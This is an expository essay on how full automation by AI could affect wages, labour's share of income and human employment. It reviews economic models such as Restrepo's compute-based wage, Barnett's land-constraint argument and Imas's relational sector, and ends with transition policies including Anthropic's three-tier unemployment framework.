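People might never run out of essential work if new tasks kept appearing. Aghion and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which researchers discover new tasks as quickly as they automate old ones, so the automated fraction of tasks and capital's share of income both stay constant. This would explain the stable income shares of most of the twentieth century about as well as Baumol's cost disease does, so we can't tell from the historical record which of the two protected workers.

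*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that new tasks raise wages if they rely mostly on labour, but that automation eventually displaces workers anyway if it advances too quickly. Jones and Tonetti point out that if all tasks are complements, a new essential task is one more weak link and could reduce output. They therefore treat most inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

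Korinek and Suh break work down into basic mental operations that never change. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. On this view, the many job titles that have appeared since 1940 are new combinations of old abilities, and they gave people work because machines lacked at least one ability in each combination. A machine with all the basic abilities could do any new job as soon as somebody thought of it. The number of new occupations is therefore a poor guide to how long labour will stay essential, and a better guide is whether they still require something machines cannot do.

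### Who can do the last tasks

A high labour share benefits most people only if most people can do the remaining work. Sometimes a worker whose job is partly automated keeps the rest of it. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one badly spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better. Her income can rise, because better work on the remaining bottlenecks makes everything else more valuable. For example, a manager who no longer draws up schedules can spend that time on decisions only she can make.

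If the remaining work in an occupation requires less expertise than before, more people can do it. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, published by Agglomerations, explains that employment in the occupation may then rise while pay falls. If the remaining work requires more expertise, the experts gain and others have to leave. Korinek and Suh examine an economy in which each worker can do tasks only up to a certain complexity. As automation extends to more complex tasks, more workers are left able to do only tasks that can be automated, and they earn no more than a unit of capital. If task complexity has no upper limit, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever-higher wages, while the fraction of people whose labour is no longer scarce approaches 100 per cent.

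Edhan and Hellman find that, near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Wage statistics that covered only people in those jobs would not show the fall in total income.

Even the labour share can mislead, because it can be high while most workers earn almost nothing. Suppose the earlier economy that makes and checks goods has 100 people and 100 machines, but only one person knows how to check. The other 99 have to make goods alongside the machines. Output is 1.99. The checker earns 1.98, and each of the others earns 0.00005, about one forty-thousandth as much. Labour's share of income is 99.7 per cent, yet 99 of the 100 people could not live on their wages if subsistence cost even a thousandth of what the checker earns.

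## What wages would be if machines could do every task

Workers can earn more even as their share of income falls. Kausik (2026) estimates that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, but production still needed people then. Once machines can do every task, a worker can charge no more than a machine would cost for the same work, so wages depend on the cost of machines.

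### Paying people for the compute they save

Restrepo's model measures the value of human work in units of compute. It assumes that α, the compute needed to replicate a unit of human work, reaches a finite value for every kind of work, and that total compute, Q, grows without limit. It also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what the last unit of work or compute they supply adds to output. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

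As compute grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, the work that growth requires. If people alone did it, Restrepo reasons, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded. People may still do some of it alongside machines. Each unit they do then frees α units of compute for use elsewhere, so human labour adds to output exactly as extra compute would. If all work is a bottleneck,

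output = A × (Q + human labour measured in compute)

wage = A × compute needed to replicate the worker's work

A, the output added by one more unit of compute, is constant. Compute and labour make each other more productive before AGI, but afterwards their contributions to output just add together. Workers choose whichever of their tasks would take a machine the most compute, because that task pays best.

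The economy that makes and checks goods, with output = 2ab ÷ (a + b) and one worker, illustrates this. Suppose one unit of compute can make one unit of goods, but checking one unit takes nine. The worker checks, and once there are at least three units of compute,

output = (Q + 9) ÷ 8

Each unit of compute adds 0.125 to output, and the worker saves nine units, so she earns 1.125. With 100 units of compute, output is 13.6 and labour's share is about 8 per cent. With a million units, output is about 125,000 and labour's share is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent, but she still earns 1.125.

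Supplementary work pays less than its replacement cost. Suppose replicating a musician's concert would take 20 units of compute, which would add 2.5 to output elsewhere. The concert's replacement cost is then 2.5. If audiences value one more concert at 1.5, nobody automates concerts, and the musician earns 1.5. If the price rose above 2.5, machines would start giving concerts. People can therefore keep such work indefinitely, but their wages from it can't grow with the economy.

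Labour's share of income can be no larger than human brainpower's share of all computing power. Restrepo puts a brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and all machines together at 10²¹, citing an estimate for early 2023. He thinks the machine total could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the human contribution negligible. But by the same figures, eight billion brains had at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the machines in 2023. Even if software that could do any job had arrived then, labour's share need not have collapsed until there was far more hardware to run it.

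Restrepo also models machines doing scientific research as new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and the parameter for how fast ideas get harder to find is 2, technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. His equations imply that wages would also grow by 10 per cent a year, because the compute each worker saves becomes more productive. So a worker's pay has a ceiling when measured in compute, but its purchasing power may keep rising.

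### Whether workers gain

Restrepo claims that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. To prove this, he imagines moving 1 per cent of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they produce things the old way. With constant returns, they would produce 1 per cent of what the whole workforce used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current pay. In competitive markets, no such move can raise total output, so their current pay must be at least as high as their old pay. The result applies only to total wages, so people with particular skills can still earn less than before.

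Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no compute, whereas today's economy is partly automated. They consider it unclear whether workers would gain if today's economy became fully automated, and they cite research showing that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

In the checking example, the worker earns more under full automation than she would with no machines, but less than she did under partial automation. With no machines, she would divide her time between making and checking goods, and earn 0.5. With 100 machines that could make goods but not check them, she earned 1.96. Once machines can also check, she earns 1.125, which is more than twice the first wage but more than 40 per cent below the second.

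How suddenly the loss comes depends on what was limiting automation. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, workers move gradually to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If software is the limit and compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as software can do it. In this case wages jump up or down, and when machines become able to do the last task that a group of workers can do, those workers' pay drops at once because they have no other tasks to move to. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because some tasks need better software before they can be automated and others need cheaper computing.

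They also question whether compute can keep growing. Microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Software has made up for much of this slowdown. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. If compute stopped growing, labour's share in Restrepo's model would settle above zero.

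Their remaining objection is to constant returns. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if machines did all the work. Tastes also change as people get richer, and they spend more on healthcare, education and entertainment. Restrepo's formula cannot account for this because it treats consumers' wants as part of the production technology.

### Better uses for compute

Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it does best relative to its own alternatives. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. Compute is also limited, and human work does not require it.

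In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith adds that if income reached $10 million per person, people would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

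He also argues that no amount of extra compute would change this, because a richer society would want more from AI and the value of its best uses would rise without limit. Restrepo's model has the same mechanism but does not support that claim, because the value of one more unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and settles at A. However rich patients were, they would not pay a human $2,000 for an appointment if a machine could provide an equally good one with $50 of compute. Restrepo also points out that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. A very large country trading with a small one may make both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices at which the small country sells.

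In reply to the general argument, Barnett (2025) says in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees people some wage, but not one they can live on. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the amount in Smith's example adds only $100 in its best remaining use. Firms then use it for medicine too. The human doctor does a fifth as much as the machine, so she earns $20 an hour, a tenth of what her hour was worth before. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and patients to treat. Whether she can live on $20 an hour depends on the price of food and housing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that there need not be as many jobs as people who want them, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same points about wages and the number of jobs.

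Smith accepts much of this. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stresses that he was describing a possibility that depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people stopped using them because the urban land and human attention they needed had become more valuable in other uses. AI could displace people in the same way by raising the price of energy, and Smith now favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. He thinks the market might protect people anyway, because chips are hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law.

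Smith and Barnett mostly differ over which resource will run short. If chips run short, there will be too few machines to do every task, and people will earn a good living from the tasks that remain. If land or energy runs short, people will have to outbid the machines' owners for things they need to stay alive.

Chips are the scarce input for now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of computing. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. That could exceed the American workforce but not the world's, so even if these agents could do any job, there would be too few of them to do all the work. But the same hardware could run billions of agents on cheaper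 models, so this scarcity would end if those models became good enough.

### A ceiling in dollars

Restrepo's wage formula gives an estimated ceiling on hourly pay for mental work, which is the price of enough computing to match a human brain for an hour. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, such as counting the calculations needed to model the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from artificial systems that imitate part of it. He concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

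Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision common in AI work. Renting one for an hour cost $2.95 on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The ceiling on a worker's hourly wage is that price multiplied by the number of chips needed to do the worker's job.

| Calculations per second needed | H100 chips | Ceiling on hourly wage |
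|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.03 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.95 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $295 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | $2.95 million |

The plausible range for a 40-hour week runs from about $1.20 to $11,800, so we can't tell from this calculation whether people could live on their wages. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about how much computation the brain does. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of the H100's hourly rental price in mid-October, $2.74 and $3.53, and that difference is tiny compared with the ten-thousand-fold range in wages.

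The true ceiling may be higher than the table suggests. Chips seldom run at full speed, and a machine that matched a brain would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. Physical work requires a robot as well as a chip. Most importantly, $2.95 is the rent for a chip that cannot yet do every job. If an H100 could do an hour of a lawyer's work, law firms would bid up the rent until chip makers caught up with demand.

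But the ceiling could also drop quickly. An AI system may need far less computing than a brain does for a given task, because it need not work the same way. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. One more year at that pace would bring a ceiling of $2.95 down to about 23 cents. For people whose wages equalled the ceiling to make up the difference, demand for compute would have to rise or the things they buy would have to get cheaper.

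### When land runs short

Barnett's case for very low wages is that some things cannot multiply along with machines. Copying the whole Earth, with its people, tools and land, would double output. Doubling only the people and machines would not, because each would have half as much land to work with. A simple formula shows the effect:

output = land^0.3 × (machines + labour)^0.7

The quantities of land and labour are each fixed at 1, and a machine can do whatever a worker can. Land earns 30 per cent of income, and machines and labour split the rest in proportion to their numbers.

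| Machines | Output | Wage | Income from land | Income from machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.36 | 0.34 | 1.61 | 3.41 |
| 64 | 18.6 | 0.20 | 5.57 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 0.18 | 7.59 | 17.5 |

Output rises 25-fold while the wage falls by three-quarters. If a person needs 0.20 to live on, wages drop below subsistence at about 64 machines, when output is more than 18 times its starting level. The wage falls because each worker has less land to work with, not because employers have become less generous or workers less productive on a given piece of land.

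Restrepo's argument about the zone without AI also fails when some resources are fixed, because people there would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land. He acknowledges this, but answers that income from everything except compute would still rise. In the table, combined income from wages and land does rise, from 1.00 to 7.76. A worker who owned the land would be nearly eight times better off. A worker who rented her home would earn a lower wage, while her landlord's property would be 25 times more valuable to other people.

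Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth repeatedly pushed living standards back towards subsistence in a similar way. But wages had a floor, because if they fell too low for people to survive, the number of workers shrank and wages recovered. Barnett argues that machines remove this floor because they can keep multiplying as long as a worker's wage exceeds a machine's upkeep. He expects a machine to need no more energy than a person for the same work, and probably less, since it does not tire or lose concentration. Data centres could also take over farmland, making food more expensive as wages fell.

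The 30 per cent share may overstate the problem. In a 2025 essay on the ambiguous effect of full automation on wages, Trammell notes that natural resources currently earn a relatively small share of income, so he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from ours. If land's share were 5 per cent, 100 machines per worker would lower wages by about 21 per cent instead of 75. But an economy with 100 machines per worker might be very different from ours, and land or energy could earn a much larger share once everything else was abundant.

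Better technology can also offset the shortage. In the table's economy, keeping the wage at 0.70 with 100 machines would take technology four times as productive as at the start. Keeping it above subsistence would take an improvement of only 14 per cent. Since full automation would include research, Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to offset the shortage for many years, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is sound for the very long run, but wages could still rise for centuries first.

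### What keeps wages above subsistence

Even if no resources were fixed, full automation could raise or lower wages, depending largely on the cost of a machine. Suppose, in a version of Trammell's model, that equipment earns a third of income, each worker uses £100,000 worth of it, and robots need equipment as people do. Investors divide their money between robots and equipment so that both earn the same return, which happens when each worker or robot has equipment worth half the price of a robot.

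The price of a robot affects wages because it determines whether investors would rather buy more equipment for existing workers or add robots as workers. If a robot costs £200,000, wages stay where they are, however many robots there are. If it costs £1.6 million, nobody buys one until equipment has reached £800,000 per worker, by which time wages have doubled. If it costs £25,000, equipment falls to £12,500 per worker and wages halve. If it costs £200, wages fall to a tenth of their current level, which might well be too little to live on.

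Trammell uses the same reasoning to argue that, contrary to a common intuition, people may still pay a decent wage for a job that a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, people will pay a lot for it, so the worker's pay need not fall. He also criticises Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would settle at a low level once machines could replace people completely. The result depends on which parameter of their formula stays fixed as machines become perfect substitutes. He sees no particular reason for their choice, and another could give a far higher wage.

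Workers can still lose if investors stop providing them with tools. Suppose some factories run entirely on machines while others combine workers with equipment, and equipment again earns a third of the income in the second group. If the return on capital in the machine-only factories quadruples, owners move equipment out of the other factories until it earns four times as much there too. Each worker is left with an eighth of the equipment and half the wage. This can happen even if land is not scarce. Restrepo's model leaves it out because compute is the model's only capital. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the omission in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell thinks wages could fall in this way, while Fradkin doubts that it would be enough and worries more that AI would use up the resources people need.

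Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. Benzell thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are now, and Fradkin puts it at about 80 per cent. These are personal guesses about somewhat different questions. Benzell also thinks that if AI drives down labour's share of income, wages will stay up only if there is something essential that only people can do, so part of his optimism applies to an economy that is never fully automated.

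High wages under full automation therefore require that replicating a worker takes a lot of compute or capital, that investors keep equipping people, and that land and energy either stay plentiful or become more productive faster than machines multiply. Wages are likely to fall below subsistence if machines are cheap to build and need the same land and energy that people need to live. The first condition is the most likely to fail soon, because companies are spending heavily to make machines cheaper. Low wages would not necessarily mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, only because they expect people to have other income.

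## Work kept for people by preference or by law

Machines can hold down a worker's pay only if customers would accept a machine in her place. If parents insist on a human nanny, cheaper robots do not limit what she can charge. Work like hers is the strongest objection to the idea of an end state without human labour, because better technology would not obviously eliminate such work.

In some services, such as care, worship, sport and live performance, the customer is buying a person's presence. Some goods, such as a hand-thrown bowl or an original painting, sell for more because a person made them. The law also reserves certain roles for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) points out that politicians, judges and company officers must be natural persons. Many medical and legal services also need a human doctor or lawyer.

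### Why people might insist on a person

Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, gives three reasons why customers may care about how a task is done as well as the quality of the result. They may find beauty in the fact that a human mind produced something, they may enjoy watching people push human limits, or they may want empathy. The demand for empathy is easy to overestimate. Most customers of cashiers and accountants only wanted to pay for their shopping or file their taxes, and they accepted machines that did this without empathy. But a dying patient may want someone who feels her distress as well as recognising it. Many machines now recognise emotions well, but Susskind sees no progress towards machines that feel them.

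Korinek lists eight reasons why human work might outlast AGI. He considers four temporary: the time needed to build and install machines, know-how that nobody has written down, distrust of machines, and the law. The other four are a wish for authentic human connection, identification with athletes and performers, religion, and the need for people to judge whether AI is serving human values. He expects even these to weaken as machines improve, because people who insist on a human, such as parents choosing a nanny, will have to give up more and more quality.

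How long legal protection lasts may depend on the reasons for it. If people want human judges because humans can explain their decisions, they will have less reason to want them once machines give better explanations. But those who believe that only a fellow human should judge a person can hold that view however good machines become.

Even a permanent rule may protect few jobs. Korinek expects many professionals to become a "human veneer" who pass on a machine's advice. If a doctor who used to examine 20 patients a day only has to sign the machine's diagnoses, she might sign 500, and a hospital that needed 25 doctors could manage with one. To save the other 24 jobs, the law would have to specify how long a doctor must spend with each patient.

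### The relational sector

Imas's *What will be scarce?* makes the fullest economic case for work kept for people by preference. As food became cheap, farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today, and spending moved to other things. Imas expects that once AI makes most products cheap, their share of workers will fall too, and spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of the value.

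Imas relies on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Imas claims only that labour's share of income will stay well above zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

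Imas thinks people tire of human-made things more slowly than of other goods because part of the pleasure is having what others want and cannot get. In an experiment he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group could not buy it. Buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas described a starker result to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that people would pay the same for an AI print whether there was one copy or 500. Either way, the experiment measures the appeal of owning something unique, which has little to do with why a patient might want a human nurse.

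Imas includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff in the relational sector as well as artists, and he counts nearly 50 million such jobs in the United States. But this figure is weak evidence of a preference for people, because most of these jobs include tasks that no machine can yet do. A nurse, for example, lifts patients and gives injections as well as comforting them. Imas would still count a doctor's job as relational if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, provided patients would pay more to keep that part human. A doctor who did only that could see many more patients in a day, so fewer doctors might be needed. Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs would qualify, and proposed asking customers what they would pay for each task with and without a person doing it.

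### What buyers pay for

People consistently rate creative work lower when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies that found this for paintings, music and news headlines, even when only the label changed. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

Experiments that measure what people will give up for human work find a much weaker preference. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Readers rated the story lower with the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it, even among the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that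 listeners preferred AI-generated songs but would pay less for them once they knew their origin. The effect came mainly from pop listeners, and in another experiment, with electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants and real money. Amateurs and creative professionals each tried to improve a basic game by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one paragraph of ideas and the same agent carried them out. In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of the basic one, and 37 cents to play an amateur's. Buyers also valued professionals' games less than the AI's. Both amateurs and professionals had expected to win.

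Across the studies, the AI's games had a price advantage of 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. Buyers who had to guess put the chance that a person had designed the game at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for the human-designed ones. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, any extra payment for human work depends on labels they trust.

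The human designers also used AI to write the code for their one-minute games, so the experiment tested whether buyers would pay for human direction rather than for handmade goods. The designers were strangers to the buyers, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that knowing the maker personally might matter more than a label. Still, the result is bad news for people who hope to earn a living from ordinary creative work.

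Nobody in these experiments had to choose a carer for a child or a dying parent. The closest evidence is a survey of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, conducted by the Harvard researchers Friis and Riley and summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent if AI were better and cheaper than people. About 12 per cent of the occupations, including those of clergy, childcare workers and athletes, met strong moral resistance however good the AI was, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Friis and Riley asked what people would accept, not what they would pay, so the survey is better evidence about future laws than about future spending.

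### Whether spending would keep shifting

Philip Trammell, who wrote Forethought's essay on labour as a luxury, begins by showing how a weak preference for human work could come to dominate the economy. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she consumes and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give her ten times as much satisfaction in total, but she gets tired of having more of them. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to her, human services take 20 per cent of her spending when K is 3, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

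Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero, because machines will also invent new things to want. He replaces the 10 in the formula with a ceiling, N, that rises as new products appear:

N × (1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

If N grows in step with K, human services account for only about 1 per cent of spending when both reach 100. New products can draw spending away from human services, as cars and smartphones have. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing such inventions, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today as other companies introduced new drinks.

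In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on performers is still close to zero. Today's billionaires are therefore a poor guide to what everyone would buy after a century of new inventions. Imas replies that most households bought machine-made goods in the past because they were still too poor to pay for anything better. This could be true, but it is a prediction about how people will behave at incomes no society has reached. Trammell's history covers performers and crafts better than care, where machines have never offered a full substitute.

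### Employing half the workforce

Imagine a country with a million workers and an income of £60 billion a year. Half the workers have jobs that customers or the law keep for people, each earning £35,000, and machines do everything else. The wages come to £17.5 billion. In American arts, entertainment and recreation, wages are roughly half of the sector's contribution to GDP, going by the figures Forethought gives, so suppose half of what customers pay reaches the workers. If people spend all of the country's income,

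share of spending needed = (fraction of workers employed × wage) ÷ (income per worker × fraction of the price that reaches workers)

which is (0.5 × £35,000) ÷ (£60,000 × 0.5), or 58 per cent.

| National income | Share needed at a wage of £35,000 | Share needed if wages rise with income |
|---|---|---|
| £60 billion | 58% | 58% |
| £600 billion | 5.8% | 58% |
| £6 trillion | 0.58% | 58% |

A country that became ten times richer could employ half its workers at today's wage by spending 5.8 per cent of its income on them. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, so performers alone would be unlikely to attract that much spending, but care and teaching might. Keeping workers' pay in line with everyone else's income would be far harder.

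Whether people would take these jobs depends on who owns the machines. With a national income of £600 billion, income from assets would be about £580,000 per worker. If everyone had an equal share, few people would serve coffee for £35,000 unless they enjoyed it. If a few people owned nearly everything, most of the population would be competing for the jobs. Human work is scarce only if customers want more of it than people are willing to supply, and requiring a worker to be human excludes no one. With half the workforce still looking for work, pay could fall well below £35,000.

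Patel raises the further difficulty that money leaves the human economy, because baristas buy machine-made food and electricity but machines don't buy coffee. In the £600 billion country, suppose people in these jobs spend a fifth of their wages, or £3.5 billion, on one another's services. The owners of machines and other assets must then supply the remaining £31.5 billion spent on these services, about 5.4 per cent of their income. They could easily afford it, so the loss of other wages would not in itself make this economy impossible. It would depend on how much owners wanted human services, or on whether the state gave other people money to buy them. Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries and worries about poorer countries that live by making standard goods for rich ones.

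Customers may also run out of time for these services before they run out of money. If half a million people each work 40 hours a week giving one-to-one attention to a million adults, and that attention is shared equally, each adult receives 20 hours a week. If they served groups of ten instead, each adult would have to spend 200 hours a week in a class or an audience, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. This limit does not apply to rehearsals and craft work, which customers need not attend, or to much of the care of small children and frail people, who need company for most of the day.

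Better machines would make customers' time more valuable too. Forethought points out that many people would refuse to watch most films even if paid a little, because they have better things to do. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down a free concert by human musicians for the same reason. Susskind doubts that anyone would keep preferring human work no matter how much the alternative improved, and suggests that people might even come to prefer art made by machines.

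Who earns the money depends on how many customers one person can serve. A singer can reach everyone through recordings, and streaming services divide their payments by each artist's share of streams, so a few stars can take most of the income. In Imas's experiments on exclusion, people valued a product more when others wanted it and could not have it, which also favours artists who are already in demand. A nanny can look after only a few children, so childcare has to employ many people if it employs humans at all. Mass employment is therefore much more plausible in care than in art or sport, although care has the least evidence on what people would pay.

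### Transition or end state

Full automation depends on what machines can do, so an economy based on work kept for people by preference or by law belongs to the end state, not a third category, if machines could produce the same practical results. For a worker, though, it could feel like the transition, because she could lose one job, train for another and live on her pay. During the transition, she has work because machines cannot do it, so a new invention can take it away. Under full automation, customers or lawmakers want a person to do her job, and a change in taste or a parliamentary vote could end it without any new invention.

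Both customer preference and the law protect the jobs of today's nurses and teachers. Until machines can do the rest of the work, nobody will know how many of these nurses and teachers customers want because they are human.

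## How policy for the transition differs from policy for the end state

During the transition, policymakers have to work out how to move people to the work that remains, which may mean paying for their retraining and for their rent in the meantime. Once labour is fully automated, the problem is how to organise a society in which people no longer get their income from work.

Policies that suit the transition can conflict with those that suit the end state. American governments have spent decades encouraging people to retire later, because an ageing population is expensive to support. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that a permanent shortage of jobs could justify the reverse, with earlier pensions and shorter working weeks. Economists also worry that an unconditional basic income would lead people to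 work less. That is a real drawback while production depends on workers, but Dynan and colleagues observe that it might matter little if there were permanently too few jobs.

### A severe transition in numbers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy up to 2030. In its scenarios, AI takes over or assists with cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. People who lose those jobs look for others, mostly in occupations such as construction that AI does not directly affect. GDP in 2030 is higher than it would be without AI by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one.

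In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher. Labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 per cent, but total income is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn about the same as they would have otherwise. Income from capital is about 80 per cent higher.

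Even this scenario is a transition. An accountant could become an electrician, a trade where pay would be rising fast. Her difficulty would be getting into it, and retraining, help with job search and an income while she looked would all help. The model may make the move look too easy, because it assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the going wage there and that layoffs do not cause further layoffs by reducing spending. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If robots could wire buildings, the accountant could no longer rely on becoming an electrician.

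Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median expectations about AI produced results close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down by 4 per cent. People who rehearse these situations are more worried. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 tabletop games in which people from government, business and civil society responded to crises caused by AGI. It concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the American government now has. Such games can reveal that a plan would take too long to carry out, though not how likely a crisis is.

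### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States. It matches policies to the severity of job losses, using the unemployment rate as the main trigger. Anthropic sells the Claude AI models, so it has an interest in which policies governments choose. It has promised $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for fellowships, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

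The first tier covers an economy where unemployment looks normal, at about 5 per cent, but skills that people spent years acquiring are losing their value. Anthropic would give people capital accounts, which hold investments in their name, starting with children, young adults and workers in exposed occupations. It would also fund training tied to particular employers, insure workers against a drop in pay when they change jobs, and give tax credits to firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. About 24 per cent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, so states could also help by making licensed occupations easier to enter.

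At about 10 per cent unemployment, the second tier adds longer unemployment benefits, which would start automatically, without Congress having to act. People who had used up their benefits, and young people who could not find a first job after a documented period of searching, would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Those who took jobs in understaffed fields, such as childcare or public safety, would receive more. If job losses exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would also support regulation to slow them.

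The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks while the economy produces record output. Benefits would gradually stop depending on past earnings and converge on a common minimum. Anthropic lists ways to raise money, including taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and ways to distribute it, including a basic income and publicly owned investment funds. It does not yet advocate any of them. The third tier would also include more spending on teaching, care and other work with people, partly to fill existing shortages and partly to keep paid work available for those who want it.

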